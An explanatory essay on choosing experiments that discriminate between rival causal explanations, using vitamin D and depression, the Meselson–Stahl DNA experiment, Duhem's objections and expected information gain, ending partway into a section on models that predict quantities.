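# Choosing experiments that discriminate between rival causal explanations, and why replication from a different starting point is stronger evidence

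## What does it take for evidence to tell rival causal explanations apart?

In causal inference, a discriminating experiment is one for which rival explanations of the same finding predict clearly different results. Researchers need such experiments because a single set of data usually fits several causal explanations, and further analysis of the same data rarely separates them. If two variables are correlated, for example, either one may cause the other, or a third factor may cause both. The correlation may also come from how people entered the sample, a fault in measurement, or chance.

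The value of repeating a study depends on the same concern. If an instrument gives wrong readings, a second study using it will probably agree with the first, while a study using different equipment may not. The matter is somewhat urgent because automated research systems (AI systems that propose hypotheses, run experiments or analyses and report conclusions with little human direction) can produce plausible analyses with very little effort.

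### Low vitamin D and depression

Ronaldson, Arias de la Torre and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective associations between vitamin D and depression in middle-aged adults*, studied 139,128 members of UK Biobank, a British cohort whose volunteers gave blood and answered health questionnaires between 2006 and 2010. They classed people with vitamin D levels below 20 nanomoles per litre of blood as deficient, those from 20 to 50 as insufficient, and those above 50 as sufficient. At the start, 11.4% of the deficient group had depression, compared with 9.0% of the insufficient group and 7.4% of the sufficient group. The obvious explanation is that too little vitamin D causes depression, and some biology supports it, since brain areas implicated in depression have receptors for the vitamin.

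But most vitamin D comes from sunlight on skin, so depression that keeps people indoors will lower it. Poor health could also both lower mood and keep people out of the sun. *Relationship between Serum 25(OH)D and Depression* (Mulugeta, Lumsden and Hyppönen, 2020) also used UK Biobank data. It found depression in 24.0% of people who said they did not go out in sunshine, and their median vitamin D was 31.7 nanomoles per litre. Among people who sometimes used sun protection, the figures were 12.2% and 48.6. People with a long-standing illness were also more likely to have depression (20.6% against 9.8%) and had slightly lower vitamin D.

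Selection could also produce the association. Only about 5% of the people UK Biobank invited took part. Suppose that outdoor, health-conscious people and people who worry about their mental health are both especially likely to volunteer. Volunteers who aren't outdoor types will then include an unusually high proportion of worried people, and low vitamin D will be associated with depression among volunteers even if the two are unrelated in the population. A measurement fault could also create an association, for instance if more of the depressed volunteers gave blood in winter, when vitamin D is lower (Ronaldson and colleagues adjusted for season). Chance is the easiest rival explanation to rule out here, because the sample is very large.

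### Why the correlation leaves the direction open

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* gives the usual starting point, which is that a correlation between A and B seems to indicate that A causes B, that B causes A, or that they share a cause. According to the entry, this principle does not appear to hold universally. Papineau, a philosopher of science, likewise counts two quantities as causally linked in those three cases, but not when they merely have a common effect. Selection can create a correlation without any of those links. For example, vitamin D and mood can both affect whether people join a study, and the researchers only see those who joined.

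The percentages that Ronaldson and colleagues report don't show whether vitamin D deficiency causes depression or depression causes deficiency. Among 100,000 people with those percentages, about 11,700 would be deficient, and 1,330 of those would have depression. Of the other 88,300, about 7,210 would have it. These counts fit a rise in depression from 8.2% to 11.4% caused by deficiency, but they fit a rise in deficiency from 11.3% to 15.6% caused by depression equally well. A hidden illness could also produce the same counts, with vitamin D and depression having no effect on each other, if it affected 30% of people and roughly tripled both rates, deficiency from 7.3% to 22% and depression from 5.3% to 16.1%.

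In symbols, with $x$ for vitamin D, $y$ for depression and $c$ for the hidden illness, one joint distribution has three causal readings:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)=\sum_c p(c)\,p(x\mid c)\,p(y\mid c)$$

A larger sample would fix the four counts more exactly and leave all three readings available.

An intervention can tell the rival explanations apart. Intervening means setting a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses Judea Pearl's and James Woodward's versions of this idea. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the vitamin, so neither mood nor illness can influence who ends up with more of it, and the explanations now predict different results.

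| Explanation | Survey | Raise vitamin D with a supplement | Relieve depression by other means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low vitamin D causes depression | Correlation | Less depression | Vitamin D unchanged |
| Depression keeps people indoors | Correlation | Depression unchanged | Vitamin D rises |
| Illness causes both | Correlation | Depression unchanged | Vitamin D unchanged |
| Selection or a measurement fault | Correlation | Depression unchanged | Vitamin D unchanged |

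Okereke, Reynolds and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Long-term Vitamin D3 Supplementation vs Placebo on Risk of Depression*, ran the supplement test on 18,353 adults aged 50 or older. Half took 2,000 international units of vitamin D a day and half took a placebo, for a median of 5.3 years. Depression or clinically relevant symptoms appeared in 609 people on the vitamin and 625 on the placebo. This null result is consistent with the suggestion by MGH Psychiatry News, in *Large Study Does Not Support Vitamin D Supplementation for Depression Prevention*, that low vitamin D may result from depression. It is also what we would expect if an illness caused both, so the trial gives no reason to prefer either explanation. To tell them apart, researchers would need to intervene on depression and see whether vitamin D levels change.

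### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule puts a number on how far a result should move someone between two explanations. In its odds form, for explanations A and B and a result E:

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

The posterior odds, on the left, are how much more credible A is than B given the result. They equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if A is true divided by its probability if B is true.

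Among people without depression at the outset, Ronaldson and colleagues found that those deficient in vitamin D had about 1.24 times the odds of developing it by 2016. If deficiency causes all of that excess, correcting it should prevent roughly 20% of new depression, for a hazard ratio (the rate of new cases on the vitamin divided by the rate on placebo) of about 0.80. If vitamin D does nothing, the hazard ratio should be 1. In the trial, Okereke and colleagues observed 0.97, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.09. If we treat the logarithm of the hazard ratio as normally distributed, that result is about 240 times as probable under no effect as under a 20% reduction. Someone who began with odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the 20% reduction should end with odds of about 120 to 1 against it.

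If the predicted reduction is 5% instead of 20%, the observed 0.97 is about as probable under that prediction as under no effect, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. The trial of 18,353 people is therefore strong evidence against a large benefit but almost no evidence about a small one. Experimenters can make this kind of comparison before collecting data by calculating a test's expected information gain, the average number of bits by which it should reduce their uncertainty.

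The original correlation does less to separate the explanations in the table, because they all predict it. Chance alone would hardly ever produce it in a sample this large, but the likelihood ratio between any two of those explanations is about 1, however precisely the correlation is measured. Mulugeta and colleagues report a trend across levels of vitamin D with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁷² before they adjust for social and lifestyle factors. That rules out chance, but it doesn't distinguish low vitamin D causing depression from depression lowering vitamin D. The steady gradient from deficient to sufficient, which people often take as a sign of causation, doesn't distinguish them either, because worse depression could keep people indoors for longer and produce a gradient too.

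Some features of observational data separate rival explanations better than this. Ronaldson and colleagues measured vitamin D years before they measured new depression, and that order is less likely if the association arises only because depression lowers vitamin D. Depression recurs, though, so a person who was well on the day of the blood test may have had low vitamin D because an earlier episode kept them indoors over the winter. The time order does very little to rule out poor health or sedentary habits as a common cause, since these can precede both low vitamin D and depression.

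Statistical adjustment has a similar weakness. When Mulugeta and colleagues adjusted for social and lifestyle factors, including time outdoors, the odds ratio for depression per 50% higher vitamin D moved from 0.87 to 0.95, so more than half of the association disappeared. This would be expected if a common cause produced both depression and low vitamin D, but also if depression kept people indoors. Time outdoors would then be a step on the path from depression to low vitamin D, and adjusting for it would remove part of the association.

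Evidence discriminates between two explanations to the extent that one fits it better than the other. An explanation can fit the data perfectly and still fit no better than its rivals. Fa and Culjak (2026) got opposite conclusions about vitamin D from two AI agents working on the same survey. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, they argue that without new measurements designed to discriminate, extra analysis typically just adds more plausible stories. They draw on Pearl's point that causal conclusions rest on assumptions about how the data arose, which the same correlations cannot test.

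Some philosophers and statisticians would rather not assign probabilities to hypotheses, as prior odds require. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo reaches a similar rule through what she calls severe testing. Under her rule, data support a claim only if the claim has passed a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. The survey correlation does not meet that standard as evidence that vitamin D prevents depression, because the survey would very likely have found the correlation even if vitamin D did not prevent depression.

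### What else a prediction depends on

The 240 to 1 above assumes that the participants were deficient, since a supplement can't cure a deficiency people don't have. Ducki, Jach and colleagues (2026), in *Vitamin D as a Lifespan Neuroimmune Signal in Psychiatry*, point out that the average vitamin D level in the parent trial from which Okereke and colleagues drew their participants was 30.8 nanograms per millilitre, or about 77 nanomoles per litre. This is far above the cut-off of 50 for sufficiency. Even if deficiency causes depression, a supplement should do little for people with levels that high, so the likelihood ratio falls back towards 1. Ducki and colleagues therefore read the trial as evidence against giving vitamin D to everyone to prevent depression, but leave open whether correcting a deficiency helps.

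An auxiliary assumption is anything else that must be true for the explanation being tested to yield its prediction, such as that the instrument works or, here, that the participants have a deficiency to correct. A failed prediction counts against the explanation only to the extent that people trust the auxiliary assumptions.

Genetic studies replace this assumption with others. Mendelian randomisation treats gene variants that slightly raise or lower vitamin D from conception as a natural intervention, because later depression cannot have altered them. It assumes that the variants affect depression only through vitamin D. Mulugeta and colleagues ran the method in both directions. Variants that raise vitamin D showed no clear effect on depression (odds ratio 0.97 per 50% more vitamin D, interval 0.90 to 1.05), while genetic liability to depression was associated with about 3.3% lower vitamin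 D. They acknowledge that their study could have missed a small effect, or one confined to deficient people. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Relationship Between Vitamin D and Anxiety and Depression*, applied the method to other genetic datasets and reported effects in both directions, with an odds ratio for depression of 0.85 in their standard analysis. Both studies found that depression lowers vitamin D, but they differ on whether vitamin D affects depression. Both effects could be real, in which case the useful question is how large each one is.

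Treatment trials test whether vitamin D relieves depressive symptoms, which is a separate question from whether vitamin D deficiency causes depression. Wang, Su and Liu (2025), in *Meta-analysis of the effect of vitamin D on depression*, pooled 20 trials and found that supplements lowered symptom scores by 0.36 standard deviations. *Efficacy of vitamin D supplementation in patients diagnosed with depression* reports a reduction of 0.98, but from 15 studies with only 962 participants in total and widely varying results. Ducki and colleagues treat the benefits as a reason to run better trials in deficient patients, which seems about right.

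### Kinds of repetition

"Replication" covers several activities that test different rival explanations. Reproduction means running the same analysis on the same data to see whether it gives the same numbers. Rerunning Ronaldson and colleagues' code on their UK Biobank data could expose a programming error, but it could not show whether selection explains the result. Exact replication means collecting new data while changing the original procedure as little as possible. Repeating the study in a new cohort with the same blood test and questionnaires would help show whether the original result was due to chance, but any fault in the test would carry over.

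Replication from a different starting point means testing the same claim with data, instruments, code, models or assumptions that do not come from the original study. For vitamin D, the randomised trial does this, and the genetic work does it only in part. Mulugeta and colleagues used many of the same volunteers and blood samples as Ronaldson and colleagues, so the observational correlation that both teams report is little more than one finding. But Mulugeta and colleagues also repeated their genetic analyses with data from consortia that did not include UK Biobank, and the estimates were similar. Selection into UK Biobank cannot have affected those outside data, so it is a much less likely explanation of the genetic results.

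## Can a single experiment decide between two explanations?

The vitamin D trial provided strong evidence against one explanation but did not rule out others, and most experiments turn out that way. Since at least the seventeenth century, people have hoped for experiments that settle which of two rival explanations is correct. Most writers call these crucial experiments, and biologists often cite a 1958 study of how bacteria copy their DNA as an example. About fifty years earlier, the French physicist Pierre Duhem had argued that physics contains no such experiments, and his argument is harder to answer than it looks.

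### Fingerposts and logical trees

In 1620, the English philosopher Francis Bacon wrote that when the evidence supports two possible causes equally, the investigator has to look for an observation that would fit one cause but not the other. In *The new Organon*, he called these observations "instances of the fingerpost", after the signposts at forks in the road.

One of Bacon's examples is the tides. Either the sea moves back and forth like water in a shaken basin, or it rises and falls in place. If it moves back and forth, high tide in Florida should come with low tide in Spain, but travellers reported high tide on both coasts at once. Bacon saw that this didn't settle the matter because it overlooked a rival explanation, that water pouring into the Atlantic from another ocean could raise the tide on both shores together. He proposed asking the people of Panama and Lima whether the Pacific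 was high at the same time. He also noted that the conclusion depended on an auxiliary assumption, that the earth doesn't move.

Bacon was less careful about instruments. He suggested testing whether weight comes from the earth's attraction by setting a clock driven by lead weights and a clock driven by a spring to keep the same time, then putting the first on top of a high steeple. If the earth attracts the lead, the weights should pull less there and the clock should run slow. The logic is sound, but gravity at the top of a 100-metre steeple is weaker by only about 3 parts in 100,000, which would slow the clock by a second or two a day. Clocks of Bacon's time drifted by many minutes a day, so anyone who ran the test would have seen only drift, whether or not the earth attracts lead.

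In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin warned that investigators become attached to their own explanations as parents do to children. They start to notice the facts that fit and neglect the ones that don't. His remedy was to develop every reasonable explanation side by side, so that none becomes the favourite.

Chamberlin also pointed out that several explanations may be right at once. He thought old river valleys, digging by glaciers and a downward bend in the earth's crust had all helped to form the basins of the Great Lakes, and that the real problem was to work out how much each had contributed. An experiment designed to select just one explanation can't measure those contributions.

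Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, combined Bacon's fingerposts with Chamberlin's list of hypotheses. John Platt was a biophysicist at the University of Chicago, and he wanted scientists to apply the following steps to every problem, explicitly and regularly:

1. Devise alternative hypotheses.
2. Devise a crucial experiment, or several, in which each possible outcome will exclude one or more of the hypotheses as nearly as possible.
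3. Carry out the experiment so as to get a clean result.
4. Return to the first step with finer hypotheses about whatever remains.

Platt compared this to climbing a tree, with each result choosing the branch at a fork. He thought some fields were advancing much faster than others, perhaps ten times faster, though he doubted anyone could put numbers on it. He attributed the difference mainly to the fast fields practising and teaching this method systematically. His chief examples were molecular biology and high-energy physics. Platt's summary of Chamberlin leaves out the Great Lakes example and the point about combined causes. The omission matters because excluding hypotheses one by one works only if they compete.

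### How bacteria copy their DNA

Platt's first example from molecular biology was an experiment by Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl. James Watson and Francis Crick had proposed in 1953 that DNA is a double helix of two matching strands. They suspected that the strands separate and each serves as the template for a new strand. Biologists call this semi-conservative copying, because each new molecule keeps one old strand.

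Max Delbrück doubted that a cell could untwist the strands. *The Crux of Crucial Experiments* (Weber, 2009) describes the two alternatives that followed. Delbrück proposed a dispersive scheme, in which bits of the old molecule are scattered among new material in both daughters. Gunther Stent proposed a conservative scheme, in which the old double helix stays whole and is the template for an entirely new one.

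Meselson and Stahl (1958), in *The Replication of DNA in Escherichia coli*, tested these models by comparing the density of DNA across generations. They grew bacteria for 14 generations on a heavy form of nitrogen, until nearly all the nitrogen in the DNA was heavy. Then they switched the culture to ordinary nitrogen and took samples over the next four generations. They spun each sample in a salt solution that becomes denser towards the outside. DNA collects where the solution matches its density, so heavy and light DNA form separate bands, and half-heavy DNA forms a band midway between them. Heavy and light DNA differed in density by only 0.014 grams per cubic centimetre, but Meselson and Stahl estimated that they could measure the heavy share of a molecule's nitrogen to within about 2%.

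| | After one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-conservative model | All half-heavy | Half-heavy and light, in equal amounts |
| Conservative model | Heavy and light, in equal amounts | One quarter heavy, three quarters light |
| Dispersive model | All half-heavy | All about one-quarter heavy |
| Observed | All half-heavy | Half-heavy and light, in equal amounts |

The first generation ruled out the conservative model as Stent had stated it, since that model predicts no band at the midway position. It did not separate the other two models, which both predict a single band there, so the likelihood ratio between them was 1. The second generation separated them. If copying scatters the old material afresh each time, all the DNA should move to a quarter of the way from light to heavy. Instead, one band stayed at the midpoint and a new one appeared at the light position.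 The predicted shift of 25 percentage points would have been more than ten times the measurement error.

Testing Delbrück's scheme required one more experiment. The bands showed that the heavy half of each molecule stayed together, but not that it was a single continuous piece. Meselson and Stahl therefore heated half-heavy DNA to 100°C for 30 minutes. It separated into equal amounts of two products, each with about half the original molecular weight. These products closely matched a mixture of heavy and light DNA that they had heated separately. They concluded that the halves were continuous and that this ruled out Delbrück's scheme.

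Meselson and Stahl claimed less than Platt, who wrote that their experiment showed the two strands separating. They wrote of "subunits" and stressed that they hadn't shown these to be single strands, or even that the molecules in the centrifuge were single double helices. They were cautious because salmon DNA kept its full molecular weight when heated, so perhaps its halves held together more tightly, or perhaps bacterial DNA was more complicated than Watson and Crick supposed.

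Suppose that each molecule in the centrifuge was two double helices bound side by side, and that copying was conservative. After one generation, each old heavy helix would be bound to its new light copy, so every molecule would be half-heavy. In the next round, the heavy helix and the light helix would each pair with a new light one, giving equal amounts of half-heavy and light molecules. Heating would split a half-heavy pair into a heavy helix and a light helix, each with about half the pair's molecular weight. Changing this one assumption about the molecules makes the conservative model fit all the results above.

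### Duhem's two objections

This is the kind of escape that Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, had in mind. His main case was the speed of light in water. Newton and his followers thought that light consists of tiny projectiles, which water attracts and so speeds up. Huygens, Young and Fresnel thought that light is a wave, which water slows down. Both theories tie the speeds to the refractive index $n$, which measures how sharply light bends on entering water and is about 1.33, but they do so in opposite ways:

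$$\text{projectiles: } v_{\text{water}} = n\,v_{\text{air}} \qquad\qquad \text{waves: } v_{\text{water}} = \frac{v_{\text{air}}}{n}$$

Light should travel about a third faster in water than in air if it consists of projectiles, and about a quarter slower if it is a wave. The physicist François Arago proposed a way of comparing the two speeds, and Léon Foucault got a modified version to work in 1850. He reflected light off a rapidly turning mirror, along a path and back to the same mirror. The mirror had turned slightly by the time the light returned, so a longer delay moved the returning spot further to one side. The position of the greenish spot made by light that had passed through water showed that light is slower in water.

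Most people took this to refute the projectile theory. Duhem's first objection is that nobody can derive the prediction from the projectile idea alone. It also requires assumptions about how water acts on the projectiles. If $H$ is the hypothesis, $A$ stands for everything else that goes into the prediction, and $e$ is the predicted result, then the logic of a failed prediction is

$$(H \land A) \Rightarrow e, \qquad \neg e, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg(H \land A).$$

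At least one of the assumptions is false, but the experiment doesn't show which. Duhem was sure that physicists could have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault if they had thought it worth the trouble. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose from symptoms of the whole body, rather than a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and look at each wheel.

Pierre Duhem described a case in which a hypothesis that an experiment seemed to refute was rescued by changing a different assumption. Franz Neumann had assumed that polarised light vibrates parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener predicted that, if Neumann was right, a certain arrangement of beams would produce alternating light and dark bands. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the brightness of light depends on the average kinetic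 energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's assumption is consistent with the result if brightness depends on potential energy instead.

Duhem's second objection does not depend on the first. Even if Foucault had ruled out projectiles, we could conclude that light is a wave in the ether (the medium that physicists then thought filled space) only if we knew there was no third possibility. Arago believed that light must be either a body or a wave, but James Clerk Maxwell later showed that it could equally well be a periodic electrical disturbance. A geometer can prove a theorem by refuting its opposite, because one of the two must be true, but a physicist can never be sure of having listed every explanation.

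Later physics supported Duhem on this, since light turned out to have properties of both particles and waves, and physicists gave up the ether. Foucault's finding that light is slower in water than in air still holds. Any theory of light has to account for it, and Newton's version of the projectile theory, with the assumptions he made, is still wrong. Cassini (2015) argues that scientists can describe results like Foucault's in terms that are neutral between the competing theories, which makes the results fairly stable while their interpretation changes.

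### Dividing the blame

Duhem's first objection is correct as deductive logic. But scientists rarely treat every assumption behind a failed prediction as equally suspect, and Bayes' rule helps explain why. Jon Dorling, Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, and Michael Strevens all developed answers to Duhem that give the hypothesis and the auxiliary assumption separate probabilities and work out how the failure changes each.

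Take the planet Uranus, which in the nineteenth century was not moving as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. The prediction also assumed that astronomers knew of every planet large enough to matter. Suppose that an astronomer gave Newton's theory ($T$) a probability of 90% and the complete list of planets ($A$) a probability of 70%, and treated the two as independent. (The figures are only for illustration.) There was then a 63% chance that both were true, a 27% chance that only the theory was, a 7% chance that only the list was, and a 3% chance that neither was. The failed prediction removes the first possibility. If it was equally probable under the other three,

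$$P(T\mid e)=\frac{0.27}{0.27+0.07+0.03}\approx 0.73, \qquad P(A\mid e)=\frac{0.07}{0.37}\approx 0.19.$$

The probability that the theory is true drops from 90% to 73%, while the probability that the list of planets is complete drops from 70% to 19%. The assumption that was less secure to begin with loses more, and it turned out to be the false one when astronomers calculated where an unknown planet would have to be and found Neptune.

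Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from Newton's predictions, but the same reasoning led to a different conclusion. Gillies points out that the two anomalies looked very similar, yet astronomers explained Uranus's orbit by changing an auxiliary hypothesis and Mercury's by changing the main theory. Einstein's general relativity implies an extra rotation of Mercury's orbit of 42.89 seconds of arc per century, well within the observational limits. A rival theory that predicts the observed figure greatly changes the calculation. If the result is 50 times as probable when only the list of planets is true, because a new theory of gravity now accounts for it, the probability of Newton's theory falls to about 7% and that of the list of planets rises to about 92%.

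This method is limited because its answer depends on the probabilities people start with. An astronomer who trusted the list of planets more than Newton's theory would have blamed the theory when Uranus departed from its predicted orbit. Two people who apply Bayes' rule with different beliefs may divide the blame differently until they learn more.

Researchers can often learn more by testing the auxiliary assumption separately. *Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger, 2020) surveys philosophers' solutions and concludes that they all work by adding information about the system beyond the failed prediction. For Uranus, astronomers got this information by pointing a telescope at the right part of the sky. For Mercury, they also searched for an unseen planet but never found one. Meselson and Stahl made several checks of this kind. For example, they mixed DNA from the start of the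 experiment with DNA from the second generation and confirmed that the middle band lay 50% of the way between the heavy and light bands, give or take 2%.

Such checks rest on further assumptions, so in principle the doubts never end. Weber concedes that nobody can test all the auxiliary assumptions, and the DNA experiment shows that an experimenter can get one badly wrong. The needle that Meselson and Stahl used to load their samples probably broke the DNA into much shorter pieces without their knowing it. They were lucky, because a band's position depends on the density of the DNA and not on the length of the pieces. A false assumption matters only if it would have changed the result, so experimenters don't need to show that every assumption is true.

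Weber gives a different reply to Duhem. He thinks Duhem proved only that scientists can't choose between hypotheses using experiments and deductive logic alone, and he thinks they are entitled to use other kinds of inference as well. He finds that neither simple elimination nor severe testing accounts for the strength of the evidence from the DNA experiment. In his view, the experiment supports the semi-conservative model because that model best explains the data when combined with an account of how the experiment works (how the nitrogen gets into the DNA and how the centrifuge sorts the molecules).

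This is probably close to how biologists reasoned. The paired-helix story above fits the bands, but only with an extra claim about the molecules that the semi-conservative model doesn't need. The best explanation on a list can still be false if the true one is missing from it. Weber discusses this problem using the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's term for it, the "bad lot". It is essentially Duhem's second objection.

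Imre Lakatos, another philosopher of science, held that scientists call an experiment crucial only in hindsight. In his view, they can always keep a research programme going after a bad result by adjusting its auxiliary hypotheses, and the result looks decisive only once a better programme has replaced it. Mercury's orbit fits this well, since astronomers treated it for decades as a puzzle for Newton's theory and it became a famous refutation after Einstein. The DNA experiment is a weaker fit. The three models were already under discussion, their predictions differed, and according to Weber almost everyone at the time agreed that the result showed semi-conservative copying. Lakatos seems to be right about large theories with many adjustable parts, but a narrow question about where the old material goes leaves much less room for such adjustments.

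### Do fields that use strong inference advance faster?

Platt's paper has been very influential. About fifty years after it appeared, the biologist Fudge counted 1,320 citations, many in psychology, ecology and business research. He gives the paper to every new member of his laboratory and values it as a way of teaching students to derive predictions from each hypothesis before designing a test. That seems a good use for it, but it doesn't show whether the method explains why some sciences move faster than others.

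O'Donohue and Buchanan (2001), in *The Weakness of Strong Inference*, object that Platt never showed that successful sciences use strong inference more often than other sciences do. They also say that more faithful histories of some of his examples do not show the scientists using it, and that important advances have come from other methods. Like Duhem, they argue that nobody can list every alternative hypothesis and that the experiments Platt calls crucial are logically inconclusive. They add that he neglects the background knowledge that goes into framing a problem, assumes that science has a single method, and leaves it unclear how to carry out each step.

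The criticism about evidence is the most serious for Platt's historical claim. He gives striking examples but does not compare fields. Even if molecular biologists drew more logical trees than other scientists and made faster progress, the correlation could have other explanations. Some subjects may be easier to divide into a few clear alternatives, which would make the method practicable and also speed up progress. Platt tells of physicists who thought of a test of mirror symmetry over supper, rearranged their apparatus by midnight and had the answer by 4 a.m. An ecologist who reasoned the same way might have to wait ten years for a forest to grow. Platt calls the tractability of the subject, the quality of the researchers and the size of their grants "important but inadequate" explanations, but he gives no data that would separate their effects from those of his method.

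Platt recommended asking of any theory what experiment could disprove it. One could test his own claim, that strong inference speeds up whole fields, by training randomly chosen research groups in the method and comparing their progress with that of similar groups in the same field. Neither Platt nor Fudge reports such a comparison, so the claim remains a plausible conjecture. The case for the method itself is stronger because it rests on the likelihood ratio and doesn't depend on the history of any field.

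### How far "decisive" can be defended

*Crucial Experiments* (2026) argues that philosophers gave up on crucial experiments because they expected too much of them. On this view, a crucial experiment tests two or more rival explanations and, if it succeeds, confirms one and refutes the others. It doesn't have to be decisive, which would mean eliminating every possible rival for good.

Some arithmetic shows what this more modest claim amounts to. Suppose that before the DNA experiment someone gave each of the three models a probability of 30% and kept 10% for some scheme that nobody had thought of. Suppose too that the semi-conservative model made the observed bands practically certain and the other two made them practically impossible. If $q$ is the probability of those bands under the unknown scheme, the semi-conservative model ends up with

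$$P(\text{semi-conservative}\mid \text{bands})=\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.1\,q}.$$

This is 97% if $q$ is 0.1, but only 75% if $q$ is 1, meaning the unknown scheme would certainly have produced the same bands. The comparison with the two named rivals doesn't depend on $q$. An experimenter can therefore be nearly certain that one model is better than another but much less certain that it is true, and Duhem's second objection applies only to the claim that it is true.

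His first objection limits how strongly the bands can count against conservative copying. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the molecules in the centrifuge were paired helices, in which case conservative copying would have produced the same bands that Meselson and Stahl saw. The probability of those bands under the conservative model is then about 5%, however sharp they are, and the likelihood ratio against that model can't exceed 20 to 1. Running the same samples through the same centrifuge again would not change that limit. Counting the strands in the molecules by another method could raise it a great deal.

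One experiment can decide between two explanations if the experimenters have stated both, the two predict clearly different results, and someone has checked the auxiliary assumptions that, if false, could have produced the same result under the losing explanation. Meselson and Stahl came close to this standard for the three models of DNA replication they were comparing. The main assumption they left unchecked was the number of strands in the DNA molecules they measured.

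## How can the most discriminating experiment be worked out in advance?

Meselson and Stahl could tell in advance that the second generation of bacteria would distinguish their three models, because the predicted bands differed clearly. Most choices between experiments are harder. The explanations often give only a probability for each result, some are more credible than others at the outset, and an experiment that distinguishes one pair may not distinguish another. Statisticians can still score a proposed experiment before anyone runs it.

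### Expected information gain

In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Dennis Lindley (1956) proposed scoring an experiment by how much it is expected to reduce the experimenter's uncertainty. He derived the measure from Claude Shannon's work on information and intended it for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) reports that statisticians now use the measure widely, including to design experiments.

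Shannon's measure of uncertainty is entropy. If an experiment's result $E$ can come out in several ways, and $P(e)$ is the probability of each, the entropy in bits is

$$H(E)=-\sum_e P(e)\,\log_2 P(e).$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A result that comes out the same way 95% of the time has 0.29 bits, and a certain result has none. The expected information gain is then

$$\text{gain}=H(E)-\sum_h P(h)\,H(E\mid h).$$

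The first term is how unpredictable the result is to someone who doesn't know which explanation is true. The second is how unpredictable it would be, on average, to someone who did know. Subtracting this second term, which is noise, leaves the unpredictability that comes from not knowing the explanation. A good experiment therefore has a result that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if we knew the right explanation. A researcher can't learn anything about vitamin D by tossing a coin, because the toss is equally unpredictable whichever explanation is true.

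The formula also gives the average drop in the entropy of the researcher's beliefs about the explanations. Ginebra (2007) argues in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* that any valid measure of an experiment's information, including this one, is equivalent to a measure of how much its likelihood ratios vary. If every possible result has a likelihood ratio of 1, the experiment can't help the researcher choose between the explanations.

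### Three possible studies of vitamin D

Suppose a researcher assigns a probability of 0.5 to the hypothesis that low vitamin D causes depression, 0.3 to the hypothesis that depression lowers vitamin D, and 0.2 to the hypothesis that a common cause explains both. She is considering three studies. The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration, and the last column is calculated from them.

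| Study, and what counts as a positive result | If vitamin D is the cause | If depression is the cause | If there is a common cause | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another cohort finds the correlation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 bits |
| A randomised supplement trial finds less depression | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.48 bits |
| A timing study finds that low vitamin D comes first | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.31 bits |

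For the trial, the overall probability of a positive result is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.425, which has an entropy of 0.984 bits. If she knew that vitamin D was the cause, the entropy would be 0.722 bits, and under either of the other explanations it would be 0.286. So

$$0.984-(0.5\times 0.722+0.3\times 0.286+0.2\times 0.286)\approx 0.48.$$

The second cohort would not help her choose among the three explanations, however many people it includes, because all three predict the same result. It could be informative if her list included other explanations. Suppose she moved a tenth of the probability from the three to a fourth, that the correlation came from a quirk in how the first cohort was selected, and thought that in this case a new cohort would find the correlation only 20% of the time. The second cohort would then be expected to provide 0.16 bits of information.

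The trial's expected gain of 0.48 bits is an average over two very different outcomes. Her beliefs start with an entropy of 1.49 bits. A positive trial would raise the probability that vitamin D is the cause to 94% and cut the entropy to 0.38 bits. A negative trial would leave the three explanations at about 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33, with an entropy of 1.47 bits. She would then be almost as uncertain as before, but vitamin D would have gone from the most likely explanation to the least likely.

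After a negative trial, the timing study would yield an expected 0.33 bits of information, and a second supplement trial would yield 0.32 if its errors were independent of the first trial's. These values are nearly equal, but only the timing study could distinguish reverse causation from a common cause, the two explanations that now share 83% of the probability. If it found that low vitamin D comes first, a common cause would become the most likely explanation at 55%. If it didn't, reverse causation would rise to 77%.

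The formula can only rank studies that somebody has thought of, and the table leaves out a better one. She could relieve people's depression without giving them vitamin D and see whether their vitamin D rises. If that happened with probability 0.8 under reverse causation and 0.05 under the other two explanations, the study would yield an expected 0.48 bits after the negative trial.

Studies of whether low vitamin D precedes depression have had conflicting results. Ronaldson and colleagues found that it preceded new depression in UK Biobank. But *Mid-life serum Vitamin D concentrations were associated with incident dementia* cites Pro.V.A., a study of older adults in which low vitamin D was associated with depressive symptoms at the same point in time but did not predict later symptoms.

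Measuring an experiment's value in bits gives equal weight to every distinction between explanations, whether or not anyone would act on it, so Lindley's distinction between knowledge and decisions applies here too. For example, a doctor deciding whether to prescribe vitamin D to prevent depression has little use for a study that separates reverse causation from a common cause, since the tablets wouldn't prevent depression under either explanation.

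### Models that predict a quantity

Many rival explanations are equations that predict a number instead of a yes or no. In 1965, William Hunter and Albey Reiner proposed that, to choose between two such equations, experimenters fit both to the existing data, then run the next experiment at the setting where their predictions are furthest apart.

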